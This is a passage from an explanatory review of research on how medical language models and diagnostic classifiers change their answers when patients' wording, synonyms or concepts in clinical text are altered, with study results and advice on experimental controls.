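| Average length in words | 117 | 261 | 301 |
| Gives the patient's age as a number | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Adds at least one clinically relevant detail | 22.6% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Realism, as rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.89 | 4.64 | 4.19 |

All 12 models were less accurate on both patient versions. The average drop was 9.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), and the error rate rose by about a quarter. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their drops were no smaller. The largest, Mistral Small 24B, fell from 75.2% on the clinical versions to 63.5% on the patient versions.

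The study also allows a rough comparison with the flip rates above. Singh and colleagues measured how often a model chose the same option for the clinical version and a patient version, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The average was 0.57. With four options, two unrelated sets of answers would agree about 25% of the time, so the actual share of matching answers, $p$, follows from

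$$\frac{p - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.57, \qquad p \approx 0.68$$

About a third of the answers changed, compared with 7% to 17% for the rewordings that Alkaeed and colleagues tested. The models and questions differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a patient's whole account affects the answers of small open models considerably more than a change of terms or sentence structure does.

#### A patient who sees no spirits

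One case involves a 53-year-old shopkeeper with frontotemporal dementia, which often affects behaviour and language before memory. He has become rude to customers, can't manage his accounts and struggles to find words. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations. Eight of the 11 models in this comparison chose the correct answer, listed in the exam as Pick's disease.

In the cultural version, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of the 11 models now chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, and only two chose Pick's disease. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom.

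The socioeconomic version makes that explanation doubtful. Its patient says "I ain't seeing things" and doesn't mention phantoms or spirits, yet the answers split exactly the same way: eight for Lewy body dementia, two for Pick's disease and one for Huntington's disease. The cause is more likely something the two patient versions share. The socioeconomic version also ended with a complete copy of the original exam case, yet most models still got it wrong.

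### Vocabulary and everything around it

Since the patient versions were longer, often gave no exact age and usually added details such as a home remedy, Singh and colleagues checked whether any of these could explain the penalty:

- *Length.* The penalty was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half.
- *Age.* Each patient version without a numeric age cost about 2.1 points. On the 299 questions where both patient versions gave the age, the penalty was 8.5 points.
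- *Added details.* Three language models counted the clinically relevant additions, and by none of the three counts did the penalty grow with their number. It was 9.4 points on the 344 questions where neither patient version had more than one.
- *Memorised questions.* The penalty was 9.0 points on cases from MedQA's test set and 9.7 on cases from its training set. There were only 139 test cases, so this rules out only a large effect.

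On the 106 questions that met both the age condition and the limit on additions, the penalty was 6.5 points, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 10.5. Age and additions together may therefore explain a fair part of the total penalty or hardly any of it.

The most useful check came from a generation error. In 84 of the socioeconomic retellings, Gemini had added the original exam case word for word after the patient's story, so these texts contained both the patient's words and the clinical terms for the same findings. If unfamiliar vocabulary were the only problem, most of the penalty should have disappeared, but it was still 6.8 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 10.6. The 84 cases aren't a random sample, but they suggest that the surrounding story lowers accuracy even when the model also has the clinical wording.

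Singh and colleagues describe the penalty as sensitivity to these particular retellings and don't conclude that register alone causes it. Gemini wrote the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient versions at 0.90. A higher temperature makes a language model pick less probable tokens more often, so the patient versions could be stranger for reasons unrelated to how patients talk. The patient versions were also in the first person, while the clinical ones were in the third. A plain first-person retelling, generated at the same temperature and of similar length, would help to separate these causes, but the experiments didn't include one.

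They also caution that the voices don't represent real communities. The shopkeeper in the cultural version says that words hide from his tongue like shy birds in a thicket, which few patients would say to a doctor. A model could do poorly on such prose but do well on an ordinary description of the same symptoms.

#### Signs inside the model

Mishra and colleagues changed the register while adding much less narrative. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 MedQA questions in four registers: textbook prose, plain patient language, a clinician's abbreviated notes, and colloquial language with fillers such as "lol". Each question came with either the correct answer or a wrong one.

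The researchers then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal values whether the proposed answer is correct. They trained it only on the textbook versions. When they tested it on the other registers, its AUROC fell by 0.095 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop was largest for clinicians' notes. It was smallest for plain patient language in three of the four models, which had 2 to 8 billion weights. AUROC fell by 0.21 when the researchers moved from MedQA to MedMCQA, the Indian exam questions.

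The internal difference between right and wrong answers therefore mostly remains when the wording changes to patients' language. This fits Singh and colleagues' view that the models' difficulty comes more from reading the accounts than from lacking medical knowledge. The evidence is indirect, though, because judging one proposed answer is easier than choosing among several. The researchers also reported the best-performing layer for each register, which makes the probe look slightly more robust than it would be in use.

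### Rewriting the account before answering

If the model can restate a patient's account in clinical language, it could do this first and then diagnose from its own restatement. Singh and colleagues tried this and several simpler remedies. The table gives average accuracy in percent for 11 models, and the penalty in points:

| Method | Clinical version | Patient versions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
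| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |
| Extract the facts into a fixed form, then answer | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |

The researchers told models to ignore the patient's language, health literacy and cultural framing, and to concentrate on the objective facts. This instruction narrowed the accuracy gap between the clinical and patient versions, but only because accuracy on the clinical versions fell. Accuracy on the patient versions hardly changed. The researchers tried one wording, and another might work better.

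In the rewriting method, the model first rewrote the patient's account as a short third-person case in standard medical terms. Its instructions were to keep every symptom, number and finding, to drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor, and to add nothing. In a second step, the same model answered using only the rewritten case. This halved the penalty and raised accuracy on the patient versions by 3.9 points. On diagnosis questions alone, the penalty fell from 10.2 to 5.4 points. In the dementia case, correct answers rose from two to eight of 11 for the cultural version and from two to five for the socioeconomic one.

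Rewriting and step-by-step reasoning were equally accurate on the patient versions, so either would serve a patient equally well. Step-by-step reasoning was more accurate on the clinical versions, while rewriting gave more even results across the voices. The two methods could probably be combined, but the study did not test this.

Part of the gain also came from a side effect of the method. The second step gave the model the exam's original question sentence, but when answering directly, the model often saw only the patient's version. Rewriting reduced the penalty by 3.3 points on the 207 cases where both patient versions already contained the original sentence, compared with 5.6 points on the other cases. This is consistent with the other benchmark, where many answers changed when only the final question was different.

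The fixed form had separate fields for items such as symptoms, medication and test results. It produced nearly the same penalty as rewriting, but overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower. The form kept 72% to 73% of the facts in the patient versions, compared with 81% to 84% for the rewritten cases. The penalty looks small only because accuracy fell on the clinical versions too. A developer who reported the penalty alone would miss that every group of patients was worse off.

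#### Invented details

When models rewrote an account, they often added details that it didn't contain. They added a numeric age in 34% of the rewritten patient versions, and half of these ages were at least 8 years off. They added a vital sign, laboratory value or drug dose in 29% of the rewritten socioeconomic versions and 19% of the cultural ones. About 12% of the added values matched the original exam case, so the models sometimes seem to have remembered the case from training.

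Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Lost facts also mattered, since the remaining penalty for patient versions disappeared when the researchers accounted for how many facts each rewritten case had kept. They recommend that clinicians always be able to see the patient's original words and that the rewriting step use only values from the source.

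The method also depends on the model following instructions. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical version of Llama 3, often failed to produce a usable rewritten case or answer, and its accuracy dropped by 38 points. The researchers left it out of the averages in the table. With OpenBioLLM included, rewriting lowers average accuracy by about 1 point instead of raising it by 2.

### Classifiers trained on clean descriptions

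A small classifier trained only on tidy descriptions may struggle with a patient's account. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test this. For each of 3,600 sets of symptoms, a language model wrote a clean description, one with medium noise and one with heavy noise. "Noise" here includes vague wording, everyday expressions, hesitations and digressions.

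The researchers fine-tuned three models on clean descriptions and tested them on all three kinds. Flan-T5 differs from the other two in that it generates its answer as text. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Descriptions | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Medium noise | 86.7 | 83.8 | 92.5 |
| Heavy noise | 79.2 | 86.2 | 87.1 |

As with the DDXPlus classifiers, scores on clean texts were nearly perfect and did not predict the drop. Clinical pretraining again did not clearly help, since ClinicalBERT did worse than BERT with medium noise and better with heavy noise. ClinicalBERT also did slightly better with heavy noise than with medium noise, but this may be chance. All nine percentages are consistent with 240 test texts of each kind, in which case the difference would be only six texts.

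The noisy descriptions change the evidence too. In the published example, a patient with psoriasis first reports sensitive skin and dents in the nails. The heavy-noise version adds terrible itching, hives, a high pollen count and a new cat. A doctor who read it might well consider an allergy, but the benchmark would mark a classifier wrong for predicting one. The benchmark therefore can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from unfamiliar words, though it is a reasonable test of how well these classifiers would handle rambling descriptions from patients.

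### Interviews, larger models and human doctors

A doctor who doesn't understand a patient's expression can ask what it means. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. Seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters interviewed simulated patients. Another language model played the patients, using 300 medical records from DDXPlus and a real emergency department. Each difficult patient had two of six problems, such as poor memory, limited health literacy, distress or reluctance to mention something embarrassing.

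Every model made fewer correct diagnoses with these patients than with clear ones. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and Mistral 7B from 58.0% to 33.5%. The four largest models lost 15 to 17 percentage points, and the three smallest lost 22 to 25. Medical models lost about as much as general ones of similar size. Singh and colleagues did not find that larger models lost less, but the models they tested had at most 24 billion parameters and could not ask questions.

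Mansouri and colleagues also sorted the failed interviews by cause. In 38%, the model never clarified an everyday expression, such as "sugar problems" for type 2 diabetes. In 44%, an irrelevant remark misled it, as when a patient with pneumonia talked at length about a family trip. In the remaining 18%, it settled on a diagnosis too early. Vocabulary was a common cause of failure, but not the most common. Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because a patient who hides their drinking withholds evidence any doctor would need.

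These language model results all come from open models, most of them small. They are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems, which have far more knowledge and may interpret patients' accounts much better.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of more capable models. It covered eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both now have stronger successors. The researchers gave each model summaries of clinical trials and a question about a treatment, worded either positively ("Does X work for Y?") or negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). They wrote the questions in both technical and plain language, then checked whether pairs of answers agreed on the direction of the evidence. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the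 time.

Plain language did not significantly increase the effect of positive or negative phrasing. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that plain and technical questions get the same answer. The task was also easier than diagnosis in one respect, because the models were given the relevant evidence. Much of the disagreement between answers was unrelated to phrasing, since two answers to an identical question differed almost a quarter of the time.

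In an earlier test, Marzyeh Ghassemi and other researchers at MIT altered patients' messages without changing the clinical content, for example by adding colourful or uncertain language. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem themselves instead of seeking care, according to Medical Economics. MIT News reports that in follow-up work, the same kinds of change did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

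The study of three voices lacks that human comparison. Its physicians checked the retellings for missing facts and rated their realism, but they didn't try to diagnose the patients. If doctors also chose Lewy body dementia for the shopkeeper more often after reading the patient versions, the retellings would be partly at fault. Singh and colleagues have published all 3,000 texts, so other researchers can give them to doctors and to the latest commercial models.

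## From a changed answer to reliance on vocabulary

Suppose a model reads that a patient has "epigastric pain" and diagnoses pancreatitis. When the text says "pain in the pit of the stomach" instead, it diagnoses gastritis. The obvious conclusion is that the first answer depended on the word "epigastric", but this follows only if four premises are true:

1. The swap kept the meaning.
2. Nothing else relevant changed.
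3. The answers changed more often than they would by chance.
4. The model knew the replacement term.

The first three are enough to show reliance on vocabulary, because the answer then depends on which expression names the concept, but they don't explain the reliance. The fourth rules out the simplest explanation, that the model never learned what the new expression means, and so supports the stronger claim that it used "epigastric" as a lexical cue. A patient may get the wrong diagnosis either way, but a model that lacks a word needs to learn it or look it up, while one that relies on a cue needs training cases in which the disease appears without the cue.

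### Testing each premise

Programs that choose synonyms automatically often violate the first premise. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used a program that keeps the candidate whose vector is most similar to the original term's. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. Language models that judge equivalence can make the opposite error. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini generally agreed well with doctors about whether a source supported a claim, but sometimes treated a difference in clinical wording as a difference in fact.

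A stronger control is to have clinicians diagnose from the texts. One group reads the original and another reads the swapped version, so nobody sees both. If the second group diagnoses gastritis more often than the first, the new wording changed the evidence, and the model's change of answer was justified.

The second premise is hard to satisfy completely, because even a one-term swap can change a text's length, grammar and style. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave nine models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then reworded the questions. Substituting synonyms, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of the answers. Rewording "Is there X?" as "Can X be identified?" changed 25% to 35%, even though the medical term stayed the same. If a swap also alters the phrasing, the phrasing could explain the whole result, as it could in the rewritten DDXPlus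 cases.

Researchers should change only the term and whatever the grammar requires, then compare the result with that of a neutral edit elsewhere in the same note. For example, they could replace "lives with her husband" with "shares a home with her spouse". The new words in the neutral edit should be about as rare as the medical synonym, so that both edits make the text about equally unusual.

For the third premise, repeated runs of the original text show how many answers change by chance. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares two identical runs of 14 models, in which 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) differed. If a swap changes 14 of 200 diagnoses and the background rate is 5%, chance alone would produce at least that many changes about 13% of the time. Two runs are too few to estimate the background rate well, since a temporary fault during one of them would look like ordinary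 variation.

Repeated runs don't help with a small classifier, which normally gives the same answer to the same text. But some of its answers may be near-ties that almost any edit could change. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports this pattern in a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Rewording changed 114 of its 861 answers, mostly ones where the model had been uncertain. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible answers, separated the answers that changed from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.823. The neutral edit also controls for near-ties, because it should change about as many of them as the medical swap does.

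Scoring can also make an unchanged diagnosis look changed. In one of Alkaeed's examples, a model still diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease after a change of vocabulary but stopped using the requested answer format, so a program that required that format would have missed the diagnosis. The risk is greater for very specific diagnoses. When Manoranjan and colleagues looked up UMLS concepts, the lookup settled 81% to 92% of comparisons on MedQA for all models except one, but only 31% to 80% on a second dataset with more specific disease names.

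To check the fourth premise, researchers can ask a large language model to define the replacement term. They should not offer answer options, because the drug-name experiments suggest that a model can match two names in a list and still fail to use the match. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses can't define terms, but researchers can control which terms appear in its training data.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tested synonym swaps on artificial sequences of symbols. In one condition, a new synonym occurred as often as the original word and in the same kinds of sequence. In a harder condition, it occurred only in the simplest sequences. The score measured whether a model's output stayed the same after a swap, not whether it was correct. A medical version could invent a second name for a symptom and use it in half of the training cases that mention the symptom. If the classifier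 still treated the two names differently, lack of exposure to the new name would not be the reason.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 cases, with all four controls in place. Clinicians have approved every swap.

| What the model reads the second time | Answers that differ from the first run |
|---|---|
| The same text | 4% |
| The text with rare words in an unimportant phrase | 7% |
| The text with a medical synonym | 15% |
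| The text with a medical synonym, counting only terms the model could define | 12% |

Swapping a medical term changes 15% of answers, while a neutral edit changes 7%. For terms the model could define, the rate is about 5 percentage points higher for swaps than for neutral edits. Only this difference supports the claim that the model depended on the original medical expression.

### Three causes of the same drop

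A drop in accuracy after a swap can come from three weaknesses. The model may have learned the original expression as a cue, it may not know the replacement, or unfamiliar text may disturb it wherever it occurs. Further edits to the same notes can help researchers tell these apart. The table shows what each weakness predicts for the model's confidence in the original diagnosis:

| Edit | Learned lexical cue | Unknown replacement | Unfamiliar text in general |
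|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the term | Falls | Falls | Falls if masks are unfamiliar |
| Replace it with an invented word | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Replace it with a familiar concept that supports the same diagnosis | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| Replace it with a familiar concept that supports another diagnosis | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Replace it with a familiar synonym | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
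| Put an invented word in an unimportant phrase | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Falls |

Each of these cases isolates one weakness, but a real model can have all three at once. Masking and invented words can't show whether a model relies on the original word or can't interpret its replacement, because both edits remove something the model was using. A familiar synonym is more informative, and a short definition can also help. "Pyrexia, a raised body temperature" gives the missing information to a model that can't interpret "pyrexia", but it doesn't restore the cue for a model that depends on the word "fever".

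Replacing a symptom with a different finding helps identify a model's weakness only if the new finding supports the same diagnosis. If "a very high lipase level" replaces "epigastric pain", the text still supports pancreatitis. A model that relies on the word "epigastric" becomes less confident in that diagnosis, whereas a model that only fails to recognize "pit of the stomach" as a synonym should not. If "pain under the right ribs" replaces "epigastric pain" instead, even a good model should become less confident in pancreatitis, so the drop doesn't identify the weakness.

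Whether answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right is another hint about the cause. When the model doesn't know the new word, the changes are mostly from right to wrong. When the swap shifts the choice between answers the model had scored almost equally, it should also correct some errors. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the two directions separately for reworded general questions and mathematics problems, and medical studies could do the same.

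#### Problems with masking

Masking is a popular way to measure how much a word matters, but the mask itself can affect the answer. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the labelled texts used to fine-tune a classifier usually contain no masks, so its response to a mask depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a classifier trained to rate single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask, and nothing in the training data shows how to rate a mask.

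Researchers removed the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways and compared the results. When BERT classified film reviews, replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the tokens with a mask. Both methods removed the same information, so the difference must come from the method of removal.

Their solution is to add a second copy of every training text that keeps the label but omits at least half of the tokens. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens, and lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average. For a diagnosis model, this has two drawbacks. It produces a new classifier, so the results don't apply to the one a hospital already uses. It also teaches the classifier to name a disease even when most of the symptoms are missing from the text.

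When medical terms are masked, a large language model may fill the gaps with invented facts. In an example from *Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025), a program masked the medical terms in a note about a woman with reflux disease. The model's summary of the masked note included hypertension, diabetes and pain that spread to the back, none of which were in the original. Its final reasoning still supported reflux disease, which is not very surprising, since the masked note still described symptoms that got worse after eating and better when she sat up. One of the prompts also named a diagnosis for the model to justify.

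#### Misleading new words

Some drops come more from the new words than from the loss of the old ones. Hauser and colleagues found evidence of this while trying to undo synonym attacks on BERT. They made eight copies of each attacked text, replaced 40% of the words in each copy with randomly chosen similar ones, and added up BERT's scores for the eight copies. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 10% on news articles and from 90% to 6% on Yelp reviews. If the attacks had worked by removing words that BERT relied on, replacing even more words at random should rarely have restored the right answer. The attacks had probably introduced particular words that misled BERT, and the random replacements removed many of them. The method also lowered accuracy on the original news articles from 95% to 88%.

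Replacements that fit their context seem to do much less harm. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) reports that they barely changed a trained text classifier's performance. But a word can fit a sentence without keeping the original word's meaning, so this result is more about the effect of odd wording than the effect of swapping synonyms.

### Health-related and other words

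If a model depends on medical vocabulary in particular, altering medical terms should harm its performance more than altering other words. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026, JMIR AI) examined this with a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT. All three classified the sentiment of tweets and the type of disease in medical abstracts, and the GPT and Llama models also answered questions about clinical notes.

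The experiment introduced typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones (such as "decease" for "disease") or deleted words. Each kind of edit had three levels, so deletion, for instance, removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. None of the edits replaced a word with a synonym, so the results provide evidence about the importance of medical words and the effects of strange text, but not directly about term swaps.

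Over 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151. That total counts the same answers several times, under measures such as accuracy, precision and F1. The next table has one result for each combination of model, task, kind of edit and level, 72 in all:

| Edit | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
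| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deletion hurt these models most, which suggests that losing information was worse for them than strange text, since a misspelled word usually still gives a clue to the original. But the levels are not equivalent across the three kinds of edit. The highest level of deletion affects half the words in a text, while the highest level of similar-sounding words affects 30%.

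The comparison of medical and other words is less conclusive. Joshi grouped the results by the share of changed words that were medical and found that scores tended to fall as this share rose. Joshi concluded that models were more sensitive to medical terms than to other words when few words had changed, and that this difference disappeared when many had. However, the trends varied between settings.

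Even a clear difference would not show excessive reliance on medical vocabulary. The medical words in a question about a clinical note contain much of the information needed for the answer, so altering them would make even a model that understood them perfectly perform worse. Medical words are also rarer on average, and a misspelled rare word may be harder to recognize. A fairer comparison would match each medical term with another word that is equally rare and equally relevant to the answer.

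A changed answer can be hard to interpret. In one example from the study, an abstract titled "Carcinoma of the gallbladder" has the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as "neoplasm" (tumour). When the researchers altered the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the expected label. The study counts this as an improvement and suggests that the edit weakened a distracting word. But gallbladder cancer belongs in both categories, and the abstract is mainly about cancer, so the model had used the word "carcinoma" sensibly. Its score rose because the dataset allowed only one label.

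### What a stable answer leaves open

An unchanged answer also doesn't show that a model understands. For example, a hypothetical classifier might choose between appendicitis and diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. Appendicitis usually causes pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and diverticulitis usually causes it in the lower left. Doctors call these areas the right and left iliac fossa.

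| Text | Better-supported diagnosis | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and pain in the right iliac fossa | Appendicitis | Appendicitis |
| Pyrexia and pain in the right iliac fossa | Appendicitis | Appendicitis |
| Fever and pain in the right lower quadrant | Appendicitis | Appendicitis |
| High temperature and pain in the lower right of the abdomen | Appendicitis | Appendicitis |
| Fever and pain in the left iliac fossa | Diverticulitis | Appendicitis |

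The classifier passes every synonym test, with a flip rate of zero, but fails when the pain moves to the other side. It learned from its training cases only that fever with lower abdominal pain usually means appendicitis. Replacing one term for the right side with another doesn't change its answer because it ignores which side the pain is on.

Only a test that changes the concept or negates it can expose a model that ignores a term in this way.

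#### Changing the concept in diagnosis cases

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, ran such a test on large language models. They started with DDXPlus patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable. For each patient, a language model replaced the findings that favoured the true disease with findings that favoured the other one and left the rest of the case unchanged, which produced 5,383 pairs of cases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs for plausibility, minimal editing and other qualities, and 96.1% met the standard.

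GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. In 51.9% of those, it gave the same diagnosis after the decisive findings had changed. It was right on both versions in only 15.8% of all pairs, so it found the new diagnosis in

$$\frac{15.8}{54.3} \approx 29\%$$

of the pairs whose original case it had diagnosed correctly. In the remaining 19%, it switched to a third disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis in 60.9% of the cases it had got right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0%.

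All three models now have stronger successors. The rates also don't apply to ordinary patients, because the researchers chose cases in which the evidence hardly favoured either disease. A correct answer to the original case could therefore be partly luck. Still, a synonym test would have counted keeping the same answer as a success.

However, an answer can still be correct if it stays the same after a change of concept. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions they had edited, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic" or reversing a negation. In 72.9% of cases, the answer stayed the same and the model's written reasoning did not mention the new term. When "chronic mountain sickness" replaced "acute mountain sickness" in a question about prevention, Llama 3.1 8B still discussed the acute illness and chose the drug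 acetazolamide, as before.

Two clinicians then reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%. Keeping the answer was therefore usually acceptable, so the models' written reasoning is better evidence that they overlooked the edit. That evidence is also imperfect, since a model can use a word without repeating it, but the figure was similar (74.3%) when a language model judged whether the reasoning reflected the edit. A test that changes concepts should use changes that clearly require a new diagnosis, as the DDXPlus pairs were meant to.

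#### Removing the evidence

Another check is to remove the evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced chest X-rays with a blank grey image and asked the same questions. MedGemma 27B changed its answers on only 9.4% of the reworded questions, but it also gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time. For the smaller MedGemma 4B, the figures were 18.2% and 66.4%. The larger model's answers may therefore be more stable partly because it relies less on the image.

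A third model, CheXagent, does not fit this pattern. It changed its answers more often than the other two, at 28.1%, but gave the same answer without the image 71.2% of the time. However, a blank image shows no sign of disease, so "no" can be a reasonable answer to it. In a text-based test, researchers could delete all the symptoms and leave only the patient's age and sex. If the diagnosis stayed the same, its stability under synonym swaps would be very weak evidence that the model understood the symptoms.

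#### Other cues and learned lists

A model may rely on a term and still keep its answer when the term is swapped, because the rest of the text is sufficient. Suppose a model scores pancreatitis 5 points higher than the next most likely diagnosis, and 4 of those points come from a lipase result. Replacing "epigastric" with an unfamiliar synonym lowers the pancreatitis score by 3 points, which leaves a lead of 2 and the same diagnosis. In a patient without a lipase result, pancreatitis leads by only 1 point, and the same swap puts it 2 points behind. The model relies on the word equally in both patients, but the swap changes the diagnosis only in the second.

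*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* contains a real example. Two models read cases that mentioned a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, and the researchers removed that item. For Qwen2.5 7B, the lead of myasthenia gravis over its closest rival fell by 9.50 on a logarithmic scale. That means the ratio between the two probabilities fell by a factor of

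$$e^{9.50} \approx 13{,}000$$

but myasthenia gravis stayed in first place. For BioMistral, the lead fell by 6.13, and another disease moved ahead. So the smaller loss changed the answer and the larger one didn't. A family history is real evidence, but hardly strong enough to justify a factor of 13,000, so the name of the disease itself probably acted as a cue.

Testing one item at a time can also miss cues that work together. Checking single findings would have detected none of the 11 combinations that the study's reviewers rejected, and checking pairs would have detected four of them. A swap test that changes one term at a time could miss such combinations too.

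A test should include synonyms absent from the training cases, because a model may have learned each synonym as a separate cue. But a model that ignores location will also pass this test, so researchers still need to swap in terms that change the concept.

### Shifts inside a model

Since a model can give the same answer based on different evidence, some researchers have tried to measure the effects of a swap before the model answers. Vijayaraj generated clinical notes from DDXPlus cases for seven diseases and used 90 real hospital notes. Programs edited the notes in four ways: masking terms, negating findings, substituting synonyms and changing numbers by 5% to 15%. Five large language models, including GPT-3.5 and MedGemma 27B, diagnosed the patients.

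The experiment looked for internal changes by turning each note into a vector with a separate encoder, ClinicalBERT for the generated notes and Clinical-Longformer for the real ones. It then reduced the vectors to their 30 to 40 most important dimensions and trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from them. The paper defines its main measure as the share of notes for which an edit changes this classifier's prediction.

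The published numbers don't fit that definition. With no edit at all, the measure is 0.91, when a rate of changed predictions would have to be zero. The paper also describes a fall in the number as a loss of agreement between the classifier and the language models. The figures therefore make sense only as agreement, in percent, with every eligible term edited:

| Edit | Generated notes | Real notes |
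|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 69 to 70 |
| Numbers changed | 89 | 68 |
| Synonyms substituted | 73 | 60 |
| Findings negated | 71 | 42 |
| Terms masked | 35 | 42 |

Synonyms lowered agreement by 18 points on the generated notes and about 10 on the real ones. Masking had a much larger effect on both. The vectors came from ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, not from the five models that made the diagnoses, so these drops don't measure a shift inside those five models. Agreement can fall because a language model changed its diagnosis, or because the separate classifier, trained only on unedited notes, misread an edited one.

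Vijayaraj acknowledges that a fixed encoder may not match what happens inside each model. Also, no clinician checked whether the edits justified a new diagnosis, and masking and negation often would justify one. The study is therefore weak evidence about internal shifts in the tested models, although its comparison between kinds of edit is plausible.

Replacing a term with a synonym changes some of a model's internal values even if the model handles synonyms perfectly, because the new word enters the network as different tokens. Such a shift is therefore not a sign of a problem by itself. Its size is also a poor guide to whether the answer changes. Vijayaraj found only a weak relation between how far an edit moved a note's vector and whether the diagnosis changed. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a separate clinical encoder to compare original and reworded questions, and found an average cosine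 similarity of 0.966 when the answer changed and 0.969 when it didn't.

To test whether the model uses the shifted values to choose its answer, researchers can change those values directly. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with MedGemma 4B. They used a tool that splits the model's internal values into many features, and found one related to how a question is phrased. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that this feature's value was 0 for "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" and 185 for "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?"

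In 158 cases where rewording had changed the answer, removing the feature's contribution restored an average of 45% of the original gap between "yes" and "no". It fully reversed 15% of the changed answers. The feature is therefore one cause of the instability, but much of the instability has other causes. Holding the feature at a fixed value reduced the flip rate by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The experiment tested one small model on questions about images, and the feature seems to reflect how formal the phrasing is more than particular medical terms.

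An internal shift can matter even when the answer stays the same, as the lost points did in the pancreatitis example. If the shift reduces the lead of the correct diagnosis, the same swap could cause an error in a patient with weaker evidence. Researchers can check this by measuring the probabilities of the diagnoses and repeating the swap in cases with fewer other clues. If the probabilities stay the same in those cases too, the shift may only reflect the more casual wording, which is no reason for a doctor or patient to worry.
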